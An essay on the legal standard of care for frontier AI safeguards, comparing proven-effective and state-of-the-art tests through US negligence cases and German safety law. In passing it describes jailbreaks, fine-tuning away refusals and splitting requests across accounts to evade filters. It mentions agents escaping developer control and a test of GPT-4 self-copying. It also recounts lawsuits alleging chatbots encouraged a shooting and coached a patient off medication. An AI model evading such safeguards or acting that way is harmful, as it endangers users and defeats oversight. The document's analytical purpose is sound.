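# The standard of care for frontier AI safeguards: state of the art or proven effective

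## What a standard of care is and which safeguards it would cover

A standard of care is the level of precaution that the law requires of someone whose activity can harm others. Drivers, surgeons and chemical plant operators must all meet one, and a person who falls below it and injures somebody has to pay for the damage. The same requirement applies to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their models write software, answer questions about chemistry and biology, and operate computers with little supervision. To protect against misuse and accidents, the companies use safeguards, which are technical or organisational measures meant to prevent or limit harm.

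Lawmakers and judges can set the level of precaution in two broad ways. A proven-effective standard requires only safeguards that experience in use has shown to work. A state-of-the-art standard requires the most advanced safeguards available, whether or not they are in general use. German law ranks such standards in three levels, while American courts have mostly developed them case by case in negligence law. The two standards will often require the same equipment when a technology changes slowly, but they can easily require different measures in frontier AI because safeguards change within months and few have a long record.

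### Duty, breach, causation and harm

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Goldberg and Zipursky reported in *The Restatement (Third) and the Place of Duty in Negligence Law* (2001) that every US state, with perhaps two exceptions, defines it by four elements: duty, breach, causation and harm. The injured person has to prove the claim on the balance of probabilities, which means showing that it is more likely true than not.

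On the question of duty, a court asks whether the defendant owed the claimant any care, and usually it did. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes reasonable care to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk of physical injury or property damage, with or without a contract. The owner of a computer wrecked by an AI-written worm could sue the model's developer even if the owner had never used the model. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a mother sued the maker of a role-playing chatbot after her son's suicide, and a federal court in Florida let the negligence claim go forward in 2025. Fathom, a policy group with its own proposals for AI oversight, attributes that decision to the allegation that the company knew of the product's dangers and so created a foreseeable risk by releasing it.

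OpenAI is contesting duty in litigation over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. One claimant alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI replies that it had no means of knowing the shooter's intentions and no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In November 2026 the company also asked the court to dismiss several amended suits, as Mathur-Ashton reported in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (2026). How well this argument works depends partly on the state. Steenson (2023) describes how the Third Restatement, a summary of tort law that the American Law Institute adopted in 2010, treats foreseeability as a factor in breach rather than duty. Judges decide duty and juries usually decide breach, so in a state that follows the Restatement, arguing that the harm was unforeseeable is less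 likely to end the case early.

The standard of care is part of the element of breach. Section 3 of the Restatement, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*, lists three primary factors: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of precautions that would have reduced the risk. For an AI developer, that burden includes more than money, because a filter strict enough to stop most questions about nerve agents will also block some questions from chemistry students.

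Choi's *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) applies each element of negligence to AI. Choi stresses that the test is objective, so a developer cannot plead ignorance of a common technique, and following industry practice is no defence if the whole industry takes too little care. He adds, however, that a reasonable developer would not have to incorporate cutting-edge research, especially research that is not well established in practice. If his interpretation is right, and it is a scholar's view rather than a court ruling, ordinary negligence is closer to the proven-effective standard than to the state of the art, although common practice can itself fall short of reasonable care. Choi also warns that reasonableness is hard to apply where practitioners disagree, as in software development, which has never settled what "reasonable" means. He is somewhat more hopeful about AI because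 the community of developers is small and most of them use similar methods.

Causation has a factual part and a legal part. For the factual part, the claimant must show that the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. A developer can answer that an extra safeguard would have made no difference. A claimant who faults a developer for leaving out a new filter therefore needs evidence that the filter would have stopped the output that caused the injury, and the newer the filter is, the less of that evidence there will be. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes that courts adopt a malfunction doctrine in negligence like the one in product liability, where a jury may infer a defect from the way a product failed. Under that doctrine, a claimant might not have to identify the missing safeguard.

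The legal part of causation, which most courts call proximate cause and the Third Restatement calls scope of liability, excludes harm that is too remote or unforeseeable to hold the defendant liable for. Misuse by a third party can break the chain of causation. But van der Merwe and his co-authors observe that AI companies themselves warn of serious misuse, which makes it hard for them to call it unforeseeable later. Some courts have nevertheless shielded gun manufacturers from liability for plainly foreseeable misuse, and state courts may divide over AI in the same way. Choi gives little weight to the argument that a model's unpredictable behaviour breaks the chain, since the developer chose to release a volatile system without proper controls.

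Finally, the plaintiff must have suffered harm, normally to body or property. Courts often reject claims for purely economic loss and are wary of claims for emotional distress alone. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts allow both when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. Even a developer that recklessly releases a dangerous model with no safeguards owes no damages if nobody suffers a qualifying injury.

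### Standards applied after harm and standards set beforehand

Regulation can penalise a developer for a breach that injured no one. A legislature or agency sets its standard in advance for a whole class of companies, whereas a court applies the standard of care to the facts of one case, after somebody has suffered harm.

Van der Merwe and two colleagues point out that courts can decide what adequate care would have been in each case without waiting for a rulebook to be updated, which suits a technology that changes faster than regulators can respond. Many courts in many states are also harder to lobby than a single agency. But victims may never learn that an AI system contributed to their loss, and most viable claims settle before any court states a rule. The threat of damages also can't deter a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth. The three would probably choose regulation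 over tort law if they had to pick one.

Fathom objects that verdicts on reasonable care come too late to be of much use to anyone building a model. Judges and juries without technical training decide what care was required perhaps ten years after a company chose its tests and mitigations in a young and disorderly field. Fathom wants to promote its own alternative, but recent litigation supports its point about delay. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes a suit over the death of Bowen Wan in February 2026. OpenAI withdrew the model she had used, GPT-4o, from its consumer app the day after she died, months before her parents filed their complaint, so any court that hears the case will be judging precautions on a discontinued product.

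Standards set beforehand are still new in this field. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October 2026. Senators were, however, debating a "duty of care" proposal that would let the commerce secretary request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The phrase comes from negligence law, but under this proposal an official could request the evidence before anyone was hurt.

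Courts also use statutory standards to decide negligence claims. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a safety statute is itself a failure to take reasonable care. Claimants against OpenAI already rely on this doctrine. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) relays a motion that discusses eight of the twelve cases and lists four with negligence per se claims. Unless the legislature has provided otherwise, however, courts typically treat compliance with the applicable rules as necessary but not sufficient for reasonable care.

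### The main safeguards

Six kinds of measure appear repeatedly in the developers' own policies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes most of them and their weaknesses in its report series *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Developers show it examples of good refusals, then reward the answers preferred by human raters or by another AI model working from written principles. OpenAI made models trained on human feedback the default in its paid service in January 2022, and ChatGPT brought refusals to the general public that November. The training changes the model's behaviour but leaves its underlying ability in place. Users can get around it with disguised or piecemeal requests (known as jailbreaks), and further training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo it.

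Input and output filters are separate programs that check users' requests and the model's responses, and block or flag those that break the rules. Some filters are themselves language models. Others, called probes, are much simpler classifiers that read the model's internal activity and use much less computing power. OpenAI offered outside developers a moderation filter in 2022, and in May 2025 Anthropic put stronger filters against weapons-related requests on its Claude Opus 4 model. An attacker can still split a request into harmless-looking steps or spread it over several accounts.

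Tests for dangerous capabilities check whether a model could, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a network on its own. Developers use the results to decide which other safeguards a model needs before release, since testing alone doesn't prevent harm. Before OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help.

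Weight security protects the numbers that make up a trained model from theft. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters and train away its refusals. Companies that sell access over the internet have kept weights on controlled servers since at least GPT-3 in 2020, while developers who publish their weights give up this safeguard. Scaling security to the danger of the model came later. Anthropic wrote it into a policy in September 2023 and applied a stricter level in May 2025.

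Isolation and monitoring apply to agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. Isolation means running the agent in a sandbox (a closed environment with limited access to networks and files) and requiring human approval for risky steps. Monitoring means watching its actions and sometimes its written reasoning. OpenAI ran ChatGPT's code in a sandbox from March 2023 and reported on monitoring the reasoning of its o1 model in 2024. Neither measure has worked every time. CNA also mentions recent security incidents in which agents escaped their developers' control.

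Staged release is the oldest of the six safeguards. A developer gives a model to a small group first and widens access as the controls prove effective. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way, in four successively larger versions, between February and November 2019.

### Known, available, widely used, proven

A safeguard is known once someone has disclosed how it works, and available if a developer can adopt it now. It is widely used if most large developers run it, and proven if experience in use has confirmed its effect. Frontier safeguards often meet a later condition without meeting an earlier one, or meet only the first few.

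Refusal training is in general use, but the Forum acknowledges that the field lacks reliable methods for assessing how well it works. Targeted unlearning, which tries to delete dangerous knowledge from a finished model, is also known, but modest further training may restore that knowledge. Lawsuits compare the safeguards a company used with those it could have used. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), the plaintiffs in Shamblin v. OpenAI claim that feasible safer designs existed for conversations about suicide, including effective guardrails already in place elsewhere. In its complaint against OpenAI, the Wan family says that the company's rulebook lets no user override the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text, and argues that advice on prescription drugs needed an equally strict limit. No court has yet found either set of allegations true.

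Even wide use can be hard to establish. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes frontier developers' practices as often highly opaque. If there were five companies, for example, an outsider could not tell what most of them do without seeing which filters they run.

Developers replace their models every few months, which makes it even harder to prove that a safeguard works. Probes generally need retraining for each new version, and the Forum expects some current mitigations to lose their effectiveness. If a filter has worked well for two years, most of that evidence comes from models weaker than the one it now protects. By the time a replacement filter has a two-year record, the models and the attacks on them will have changed several times.

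In a hypothetical case, a company about to release a new model must choose between two safeguards that serve the same purpose. Safeguard A is an output filter that most large developers have used for two years. Another developer published Safeguard B three months ago. B did better than A in that developer's own tests, but nobody else has checked it. Running both would use more computing time and block more harmless answers.

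Safeguard A is known, available and widely used, and it is proven at least on earlier models. Safeguard B is known, and it is available if the publication gives enough detail for another company to build it. A proven-effective standard would let the company keep A. A state-of-the-art standard would push it towards B if B is actually available and better, but the only evidence that B is better is its maker's claim. The company can partly calculate how large an advantage would outweigh that doubt. It faces a legal risk with either choice. If it keeps A and a user gets past the filter, the injured person will argue that a better one had been public for three months. If it installs B, and B lets through an answer that A would have caught, the injured person will argue that the company gave up a filter with two years of use for one that no outsider had tested.

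## Three levels of demand: accepted practice, state of the art, latest science

German safety law dealt with choices like the one between Safeguard A and Safeguard B long before AI companies existed. Its statutes on machinery, steam boilers, industrial emissions and nuclear plants set the level of safety with one of three general phrases: the generally accepted rules of technology, the state of the art, or existing scientific knowledge. They rarely list the equipment that an operator must install. The best-known explanation of the three phrases comes from a 1978 decision about a nuclear reactor.

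### The Kalkar reactor

In December 1972 the licensing authorities granted a first partial construction permit for the SNR-300, a prototype fast breeder reactor at Kalkar in North Rhine-Westphalia. Fast breeders make plutonium fuel while they run. A farmer who owned land within a mile of the site asked the courts to revoke the permit. The local administrative court dismissed his claim. The appeal court thought that, because of the dangers of plutonium, parliament had to set more concrete criteria for fast breeders than the Atomic Energy Act contained, and it referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court.

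Section 7 of the Act allows a licence only if the applicant takes every precaution that is necessary in the light of "existing scientific knowledge and technology". Parliament did not define those words, and in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) the German Federal Constitutional Court held that it did not have to. Parliament had made the basic decision to permit nuclear power, and it could leave the technical content to the executive and the courts, which would have to make up the "regulatory deficit". The court preferred to tolerate some legal uncertainty because rigid rules, even if they could be written, would hold back technical development and leave people less safe. It added that parliament might have to reconsider if later developments undermined its original decision.

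The three phrases came up in this context as options for a legislature that wants to keep pace with technology. The passage is short, and the case did not depend on the differences between the phrases, since the Act used only the strictest of them. German lawyers have still built a general theory of safety standards on the passage.

### What an agency or court has to find out

A statute that refers to the generally accepted rules of technology is the easiest for agencies and courts to apply, because they only need to establish the majority opinion among practising engineers. Schmitz, in *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of ‘State of the Art’*, adds that the method must be proven in practice but need not be the best available. The phrase comes from construction law, and published technical standards, such as the German DIN norms, are rebuttably presumed to reflect the accepted rules. The drawback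 the judges named is that practitioners take time to agree, so a rule that follows their agreement lags behind the technology.

A reference to the state of the art avoids the delay because it requires neither general recognition nor practical confirmation. A method can be state of the art while most of the industry still uses something older. But the facts are harder to establish and assess. A court applying the accepted rules can ask experts what most of their colleagues do, whereas a court applying the state of the art may have to take a position when two competent engineers disagree about whether a new device works.

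Existing scientific knowledge is the strictest level. The court must establish which precautions scientists consider necessary on the latest findings, whether or not anybody can build them. If a necessary precaution is not yet technically feasible, the authority may not grant a licence (p. 136 of the reported decision, quoted by Ernst Benda, then president of the Constitutional Court, in a lecture published in Benda, Joschek and colleagues' *Technische Risiken und Recht*, 1981). An operator therefore cannot defend itself by arguing that it installed the best equipment on the market. The rule goes back to a 1972 Federal Administrative Court judgment on the Würgassen nuclear plant. German product liability law is less strict, because the Federal Court of Justice, in its 2009 airbag judgment, looked for safer designs that were ready for series production.

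The judges named no separate drawback for this level, although the difficulty of finding the facts presumably applies to it even more. Lukes, a lawyer who criticized the decision, objected that the courts had reduced "science and technology" to science alone and equated it with the whole of human knowledge. Benda, another lawyer, accepted that people could then invent safety demands as strict as they liked, including some that nobody could afford or carry out. The court limited such demands with a standard of "practical reason". The authority may license a plant once experts can practically rule out damage, judging by the current state of science and technology, and the public has to bear the remaining uncertainty.

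Marburger (1981), in *Das technische Risiko als Rechtsproblem*, doubted that this limit could work without regard to cost, because engineers can make almost any plant a little safer if money does not matter. He argued that cost is irrelevant where there is a clear danger, but that near the borderline an operator may stop adding precautions once an accident is improbable enough and a further precaution would cost out of all proportion to its benefit.

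Marburger also argued that an outsider's findings deserve attention alongside the prevailing view, but only if they have held up in experiments. Without that limit, the strictest phrase would let in more error than the two milder ones and could even permit a more dangerous plant. Safeguard B would have trouble meeting this condition, since the only evidence for it is its developer's own tests. Even the highest of the three levels, then, gives no automatic preference to the newest measure. But if a well-confirmed finding showed that Safeguard A fails against new attacks, the company would need a better precaution. If nobody had one, an authority that applied the Kalkar rule to AI would have to refuse permission to release the model.

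None of the three phrases specifies who should resolve a scientific dispute. In 1985 the Federal Administrative Court held, in a case about the Wyhl nuclear plant, that courts may not replace the executive's assessment of disputed science and risk with their own. IPPNW's *Biblis Klagebegruendung*, a claimant's brief about another nuclear plant, quotes a later ruling that repeats the point. A German judge in a licensing case can therefore leave much of the science to the licensing authority. A judge or jury in a negligence case against an AI developer will often have no official assessment to rely on and must choose between the experts.

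The phrases belong to safety regulation, but they also affect claims for damages. German negligence law requires the care necessary in ordinary dealings, and Marburger explains that courts have to look outside the civil code to decide what that care is. If a company breaks a technical rule and the kind of accident the rule guards against follows, a court will often infer fault from the breach. The company then has to rebut that inference, which in practice is nearly as hard as bearing the burden of proof. Marburger still gave liability only a supporting role in safety, partly because paying damages often costs a company less than preventing the harm.

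### Lower probability for greater harm

Under the Kalkar decision, the Act does not demand absolute certainty, so an authority may license a plant even if some chance of an accident remains. But that chance must be as low as possible, and it must be lower the more serious the type and consequences of the harm. Benda traced this rule to German police law, which lets the authorities act on a smaller probability of damage when more is at stake.

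Marburger defines technical risk as the product of the probability and the extent of the damage. For deaths, this is the yearly probability of an accident multiplied by the number of people it would kill, which gives the expected number of deaths per year. Suppose a regulator accepts a yearly chance of one in 10,000 for an accident that would kill 10 people, or 0.001 expected deaths a year. To keep to the same figure, the regulator could accept a yearly chance of only one in 10 million for an accident that would kill 10,000 people.

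The court itself required the accepted probability to fall as the possible harm grows, but it adopted no such formula for how fast. A legislature could reasonably want the probability to fall faster than the number of deaths rises, for instance because a very large disaster would also disable hospitals and government. The court also set no threshold. Marburger points out that unacceptable danger might begin at one in 100,000, one in a million or one in 10 million per plant per year, and that choosing among these figures requires a value judgment.

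Applied to AI, the rule would require a filter that blocks help with pandemic weapons to have a much smaller chance of failure than one that blocks help with credit-card fraud. Checking whether a filter meets that requirement is difficult. Benda observed that experts cannot learn the probability of a rare technical accident from everyday experience, so they have to extrapolate. They would have to do the same for catastrophic misuse of a model, but from a much shorter record.

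### Practical suitability and proven operation

On the Kalkar account, a method can be state of the art without practical confirmation. The Federal Immission Control Act, which covers air pollution, noise and vibration, sets a stricter test. Section 3(6) defines the state of the art as the stage that advanced processes, facilities or modes of operation have reached, provided that it indicates the "practical suitability" of a technique for limiting emissions. In the translation Schmitz reproduces, a second sentence gives special weight to comparable methods "successfully proven in practical operation". The current Act keeps practical suitability in the definition but has moved the reference to successful operation to an annex, where it is one of several criteria.

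This wording brings the state of the art closer to a requirement of proof. An official who applies it will look first at what has worked in a running plant, and a device that exists only as a promising design will not qualify. But Marburger, who drew on section 3(6) for his own definition, wrote that a method need not have established itself in practice, as long as experimental testing makes its practical suitability appear assured. He therefore required a successful trial, but not years of ordinary use. The German word he used, *gesichert*, is also stronger than "indicates" in the English translation, so an English reader may underestimate how much evidence the definition requires.

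The word "comparable" makes it easier for new techniques to qualify, because the operating record can come from a similar process elsewhere. If a dust filter has worked for years in cement plants, an official may accept that a modified version will work in a steel plant. Safeguard B could benefit similarly if it is an improved version of a familiar type of output filter, but would benefit little if it uses an entirely new method. Even for an improved version, a similar filter's record is weaker evidence than it is for dust filters, because some users of an AI model look for ways round the filter, and an attack may exploit exactly the part that the developer changed.

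### Scoring the state of the art in IT security

In Marburger's example, an engineer who must check a concrete ceiling learns little from a statute that refers to accepted rules. The engineer needs to know how thick the ceiling must be, how to mix the concrete and where to place the steel. German industries usually get such details from technical standards bodies and expert committees. Officials and companies in IT security have faced the same problem more recently. Their field resembles AI safety more closely because attackers adapt to the defences.

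EU laws on network security, data protection and telecommunications all refer to the state of the art, but Schmitz found that none defines it. She argues that the Kalkar levels can fill the gap because the German judges described them without tying them to nuclear technology. The argument is sensible, but it is a scholar's proposal, and a German decision does not bind EU courts.

On her account, the state of the art is an objective measure, so a company's small budget does not lower it. Cost is a separate factor. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for example, requires companies to consider the cost of implementation and the risk alongside the state of the art, and a very high cost can justify a weaker measure. Its rule on data protection by design applies both when a company chooses its methods and while it processes the data, so a measure that was adequate at launch can become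 inadequate later.

Schmitz is less clear about availability. In one place she takes it to mean that a technology is on the general market, and in another that the particular operator can get it. She also suggests that a tool may not be available in the strict sense if its sole vendor offers it to competitors only on abusive terms. Frontier AI developers compete with one another, so this could easily happen with Safeguard B.

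The German IT security association TeleTrusT has developed a method for applying the phrase. TeleTrusT's *"State of the art" in IT security* says the association set up a task force after Germany's IT Security Act came into effect in July 2015. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, worked with TeleTrusT on an English edition of the resulting guide. The newest edition, published only in German, appeared in June 2025. Euro Security's *TeleTrusT publishes updated guide ‘State of the Art in IT Security’* (2025) describes it as completely revised. The guide has no legal force, but according to Clyde & Co's *Recalibrating IT security* (2025), it often serves as a reference in audits, procurement and supervisory assessments.

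The English edition rates a measure on two axes, how far experts recognise it and how far it has proved itself in practice. Assessors score their answers to a set of questions for each axis, and the scores determine which of the three Kalkar levels the measure belongs to. A measure that rates low on both axes belongs to existing scientific knowledge, one that rates high on both belongs to the accepted rules, and the state of the art lies between them. TeleTrusT publishes the completed assessments and invites public discussion, so outsiders can dispute a score.

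They may have reason to. TeleTrusT's *Handreichung Stand der Technik* (2018), an earlier German edition, lists people from security companies such as genua, Hornetsecurity and Rohde & Schwarz Cybersecurity among its contributors. These contributors know the technology well, but their employers sell it and would gain from a demanding standard. Schmitz, by contrast, worries that standards industry associations write for their own members may fall short of the state of the art, because operators want regulators to approve what they already consider best practice. A similar committee for frontier AI would face both problems, because developers build the safeguards and also have to use them.

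Measures also move from one level to the next. In the sequence Schmitz quotes from TeleTrusT, a measure starts as scientific research and becomes state of the art when it enters the market. It joins the accepted rules as more companies adopt and recognise it. If it later loses that recognition, companies can no longer use it.

The guide is inconsistent about how a measure becomes state of the art. In this sequence, market entry is enough. Elsewhere the guide requires successful testing in practice, which a product may not have had when it goes on sale. The difference may matter little in ordinary IT security, since a good firewall can stay in use for years after its first customers have tested it. It may matter more for AI safeguards, because the model a safeguard was meant to protect could be out of use before a year of testing is complete.

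Safeguard A scores high for recognition because most large developers use it. Its score for practical proof depends on how far the assessor discounts a record that comes mostly from weaker models. It therefore falls somewhere between the state of the art and the accepted rules. It could lose that position quickly if attackers found a reliable way past it and experts stopped recommending it.

Safeguard B has almost no recognition outside the company that made it, and the only evidence that it works is that company's own tests. Its level depends partly on what "market" means for a technology that developers mostly build for themselves. If the company has only published a description, B is still at the research stage. If the company runs B in its own product or licenses it to others, B has arguably entered the market and is state of the art on the more generous reading. On the stricter reading,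 it becomes state of the art only after somebody has tested it successfully in use.

TeleTrusT aims to publish a new edition every two years, with smaller revisions in between. That is quick for a technical committee but slow for frontier AI. A filter like B could go from research to obsolescence between two editions without becoming an accepted rule.

### Other meanings of "state of the art"

Lawyers also use "state of the art" in senses that do not fit the German scheme. In American negligence and product liability cases, it sometimes means industry custom, so Safeguard A would be the state of the art simply because most large developers use it. A German court would more likely discuss that widespread use under the accepted rules of technology.

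In environmental law, "state of the art" usually means the best available technology. Schmitz reports a consensus that the state of the art in the Immission Control Act is at least as strict as "best available techniques", the EU's standard for industrial emissions. Safeguard B could be the state of the art in this sense if other companies can obtain it and it works better than A. The EU AI Act also uses the phrase, so a developer that reads it as customary practice may do less than a regulator expects if the regulator reads it as the best available technology.

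A producer can also plead the state of the art as a defence. Schmitz explains that under the EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer escapes liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time of sale. Lawyers call this the development-risk defence. It concerns knowledge of the defect, whereas the other two senses concern the quality of the precautions. Suppose a new kind of jailbreak gets past Safeguard A and a user is injured. If the law treats the model as a product and the weakness as a defect, the developer could use the defence only if nobody could have discovered the weakness when the model went on sale. If researchers had already published the jailbreak, the defence would fail, even if no company yet had a filter to stop it.

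## When common practice is enough in negligence cases

In American negligence cases, courts ask what reasonable care required instead of applying a scale like the three German levels. The parties usually begin with evidence of custom, which is what firms in the industry actually do, so a company that kept Safeguard A would point out that most of its competitors use the same kind of filter.

Following common practice helps a company's defense but does not settle the case. Justice Holmes stated the general rule for the US Supreme Court in Texas & Pacific Railway v. Behymer (1903), after a brakeman fell from the icy roof of a freight car. He wrote that common practice may be evidence of what a firm ought to do, but that "a standard of reasonable prudence" sets the duty, whether or not firms usually meet it. Custom is useful evidence because a precaution that many firms take is plainly feasible,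 while one that nobody takes may be impractical or too expensive. But every firm in an industry may also omit a precaution to save money.

### The tugs and their radios

The best-known decision on custom arose from the loss of two coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. On March 7, 1928, the tugs T.J. Hooper and Montrose left Hampton Roads in Virginia, each towing three barges loaded with coal. Around midnight on March 8, in good weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. By noon the next day they were in a gale. The last barge in each tow sprang a leak, lost the use of its pumps and sank after the tugs had taken off the crew. The owners of the coal sued the barge company, which blamed the tugs. The tugs' owner denied fault and asked the court to limit its liability.

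Four other tugs, each with three loaded barges, had left the Virginia Capes the same afternoon, and all four went into the breakwater on March 8. Three of their masters testified, and all three had received weather reports by radio. The government broadcast forecasts from Arlington twice a day. The morning forecast predicted increasing winds from the east and southeast. The evening forecast, about two hours before the Hooper and the Montrose passed the breakwater, raised this to "fresh to strong". Both tugs had radios, but neither worked properly. The radios belonged to the masters, and the one on the Montrose was home-made. The master of the Montrose admitted he would certainly have taken shelter if he had heard the reports. The master of the Hooper first said he "quite likely" would have, and later qualified his answer.

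Judge Coxe of the federal court for the Southern District of New York issued the trial decision, *The T.J. Hooper*, in 1931. He found that the masters had no reason to stop based on the sky and the barometer, so the claim against the tugs depended on whether their owner had to provide working radios. No statute required radios on tugs of this type, but Coxe held that the owner had to provide them.

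On appeal, the Second Circuit upheld the result in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in an opinion by Judge Learned Hand. He accepted that reasonable prudence is usually the same as common prudence, but said a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Courts must have the last word, in his view, because some precautions are so imperative that universal neglect is no excuse. The court held that the tugs were unseaworthy, a maritime law concept, but American courts have long cited the opinion in ordinary negligence cases. The barges were unseaworthy too, so the barge company recovered only half its damages from the tugs' owner.

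### How new the radios were

Hand's words about new devices suggest that a company may have to adopt a safeguard before the rest of its industry does. Writers on AI sometimes describe the facts of the case in a way that supports this reading. *Catastrophic Liability*, for example, describes sailing without a working radio as common practice.

At trial, Coxe found that radio broadcasting was "no new or untried thing" by March 1928. The master of one of the sheltering tugs, a witness for the defendants, testified that 90 per cent of the tugs working along the coast had sets. Coxe concluded that using them was an almost universal practice. Hand disagreed about the custom, writing that only one company equipped its tugs with radios.

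The two judges were probably counting different things. Coxe counted tugs with a radio on board, whoever owned it, whereas Hand counted the owners who supplied one. Both could be right if most tugs had a radio but nearly all owners left it to the crew to buy and repair. In that case, radios were already familiar equipment, though owners were slow to take responsibility for them.

The defendants could not show a custom of sailing without radios. Hand found "no custom at all", since some tugs had sets and some did not, and he thought the court could at least say that the careful owners were right and the others too slack. His remark about universal neglect was therefore not needed for the decision, because the court did not have to condemn a practice that everyone followed. Many later courts have still found the remark persuasive.

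They also did not have to take a chance on an unproven device. Hand found that a suitable set cost little and was "reasonably reliable if kept up", and he had unusually good evidence that radios worked, because other masters had used them to avoid the same storm. The receivers were thus known, available, widely used and proven. Coxe's account of the law fits a proven-effective standard well, since he wrote that "new devices of demonstrated worth" that common usage has made regular equipment particularly affect the standard of seaworthiness.

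An AI developer that ran no output filter would be in much the same position as the tugs' owner. So would a developer that installed a probe but never retrained it for its next model, since a safeguard that no longer works protects nobody. The case provides weaker support for a claim that a company should have installed Safeguard B, because Hand was writing about equipment he had already found to be reliable, and no outsider has tested B. The claimant could still quote his remark that those who thought a device necessary were right, since at least one developer has adopted B.

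### Doctors and accepted practice

Courts give custom much more weight in medicine. As Choi explains, American law usually holds physicians and attorneys to "customary care", so they are liable only if they depart from an established practice of their profession. Where a profession has several schools of thought, following a minority school can be enough to meet the standard of care.

The leading English case is Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee (1957). John Bolam suffered hip fractures during electroconvulsive therapy, which his doctor gave without a muscle relaxant and with little physical restraint. Doctors disagreed about using relaxants, which reduced the risk of fractures but carried a small risk of death. Mr Justice McNair told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors with the same skill accepts, even if other doctors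 would have acted differently. The jury found for the hospital.

The choice between Safeguard A and Safeguard B is similar, because the newer filter might prevent some harms and let through others. If a court applied the Bolam test to AI developers, a company could keep A as long as a responsible body of developers still considered it proper. It could perhaps also adopt B on the same terms, but it would struggle to find such a body if only one developer supports B.

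Many critics, including Lord Woolf when he was Lord Chief Justice, have complained that the courts deferred too much to doctors and in effect let them set their own standard. The House of Lords had already limited the test in 1997, in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*. St Bartholomew's Hospital admitted two-year-old Patrick Bolitho with croup in January 1984. No doctor came during two episodes of breathing trouble, and the hospital accepted that one should have. His breathing then failed, his heart stopped and he suffered catastrophic brain damage. A breathing tube would have saved him, but the registrar said she would not have inserted one even if she had attended.

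In *Bolitho V. City and Hackney Health Authority*, Spencer (1998) calls this problem "secondary negligence". A claimant who proves a careless omission must also show that, if the doctor had come, she would have prevented the harm or would have been negligent not to. The second possibility brought the Bolam test back into the case, because the experts disagreed about whether a competent doctor would have inserted a breathing tube.

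Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that a hospital does not escape liability merely by calling experts who approve of what the doctor did. A judge may reject their opinion if it does not withstand logical analysis, though he expected this to be rare, according to a case note from PolyU, a Hong Kong university. Timms Law's *Clinical Negligence* reports that in this case he found the defence's expert opinion logical and the other four judges agreed, so the family lost.

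Suppose a developer carelessly skips a test for dangerous capabilities, and a user later gets help from the model with a cyberattack. The developer could argue that it would have released the model behind Safeguard A even after a bad test result. Under Bolitho, a court would ask whether a responsible group of developers would have made the same decision, and whether their reasons made sense. Testimony that everyone releases models after such results would not be enough if nobody could explain why the remaining risk was acceptable.

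### An eye test that the profession did not use

In the United States, the Supreme Court of Washington went much further in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling had consulted two ophthalmologists since 1959, mostly about her contact lenses. In October 1968, when she was 32, one of them measured the pressure in her eyes for the first time and found glaucoma. She had already lost nearly all her peripheral vision. Her doctor thought she had probably had the disease for at least ten years.

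Experts for both sides agreed that the profession did not require routine pressure tests for patients under 40. Glaucoma affected about one in 25,000 people under that age, compared with two or three in every hundred people over it. The jury found for the doctors, and the first appeal court upheld the verdict. The state's highest court reversed it and held, as a matter of law, that the doctors had been negligent. It reasoned that the test was simple, harmless and relatively cheap, that giving it required no professional judgment, and that undetected glaucoma caused irreversible harm. The judges sent the case back only to decide the amount of damages.

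The court relied on Behymer and on Hand's opinion, although neither case involved a profession. It also did not estimate what testing and follow-up would cost, or how many healthy patients would need further examination. At a rate of one in 25,000, doctors would on average have to test 25,000 younger patients to find one with the disease. The majority had no doubt that the test would detect glaucoma, but Justice Utter noted in a separate opinion that a high reading had to be followed by other tests to confirm or rule out the disease.

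Utter agreed with the result but was uneasy about calling the doctors careless when they had taken every precaution their profession commonly prescribed. He thought the court was imposing something close to strict liability, which makes a defendant pay without proof of fault. Two other judges joined him.

Other states rarely followed Helling, and Washington's legislature responded in 1975 with a statute that described the standard of care in terms of the profession's skill and learning. But the state's highest court preserved the rule in 1979. LexPlug's *Gates v. Jensen Case Brief* describes the claim of Elisabeth Gates, another patient whose severe short-sightedness increased her risk of glaucoma. The court held that a doctor may be negligent for omitting a simple, risk-free test that the circumstances call for, even if doctors don't customarily give it. Helling therefore remained good law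 in Washington, but it is weak authority for how courts elsewhere treat doctors.

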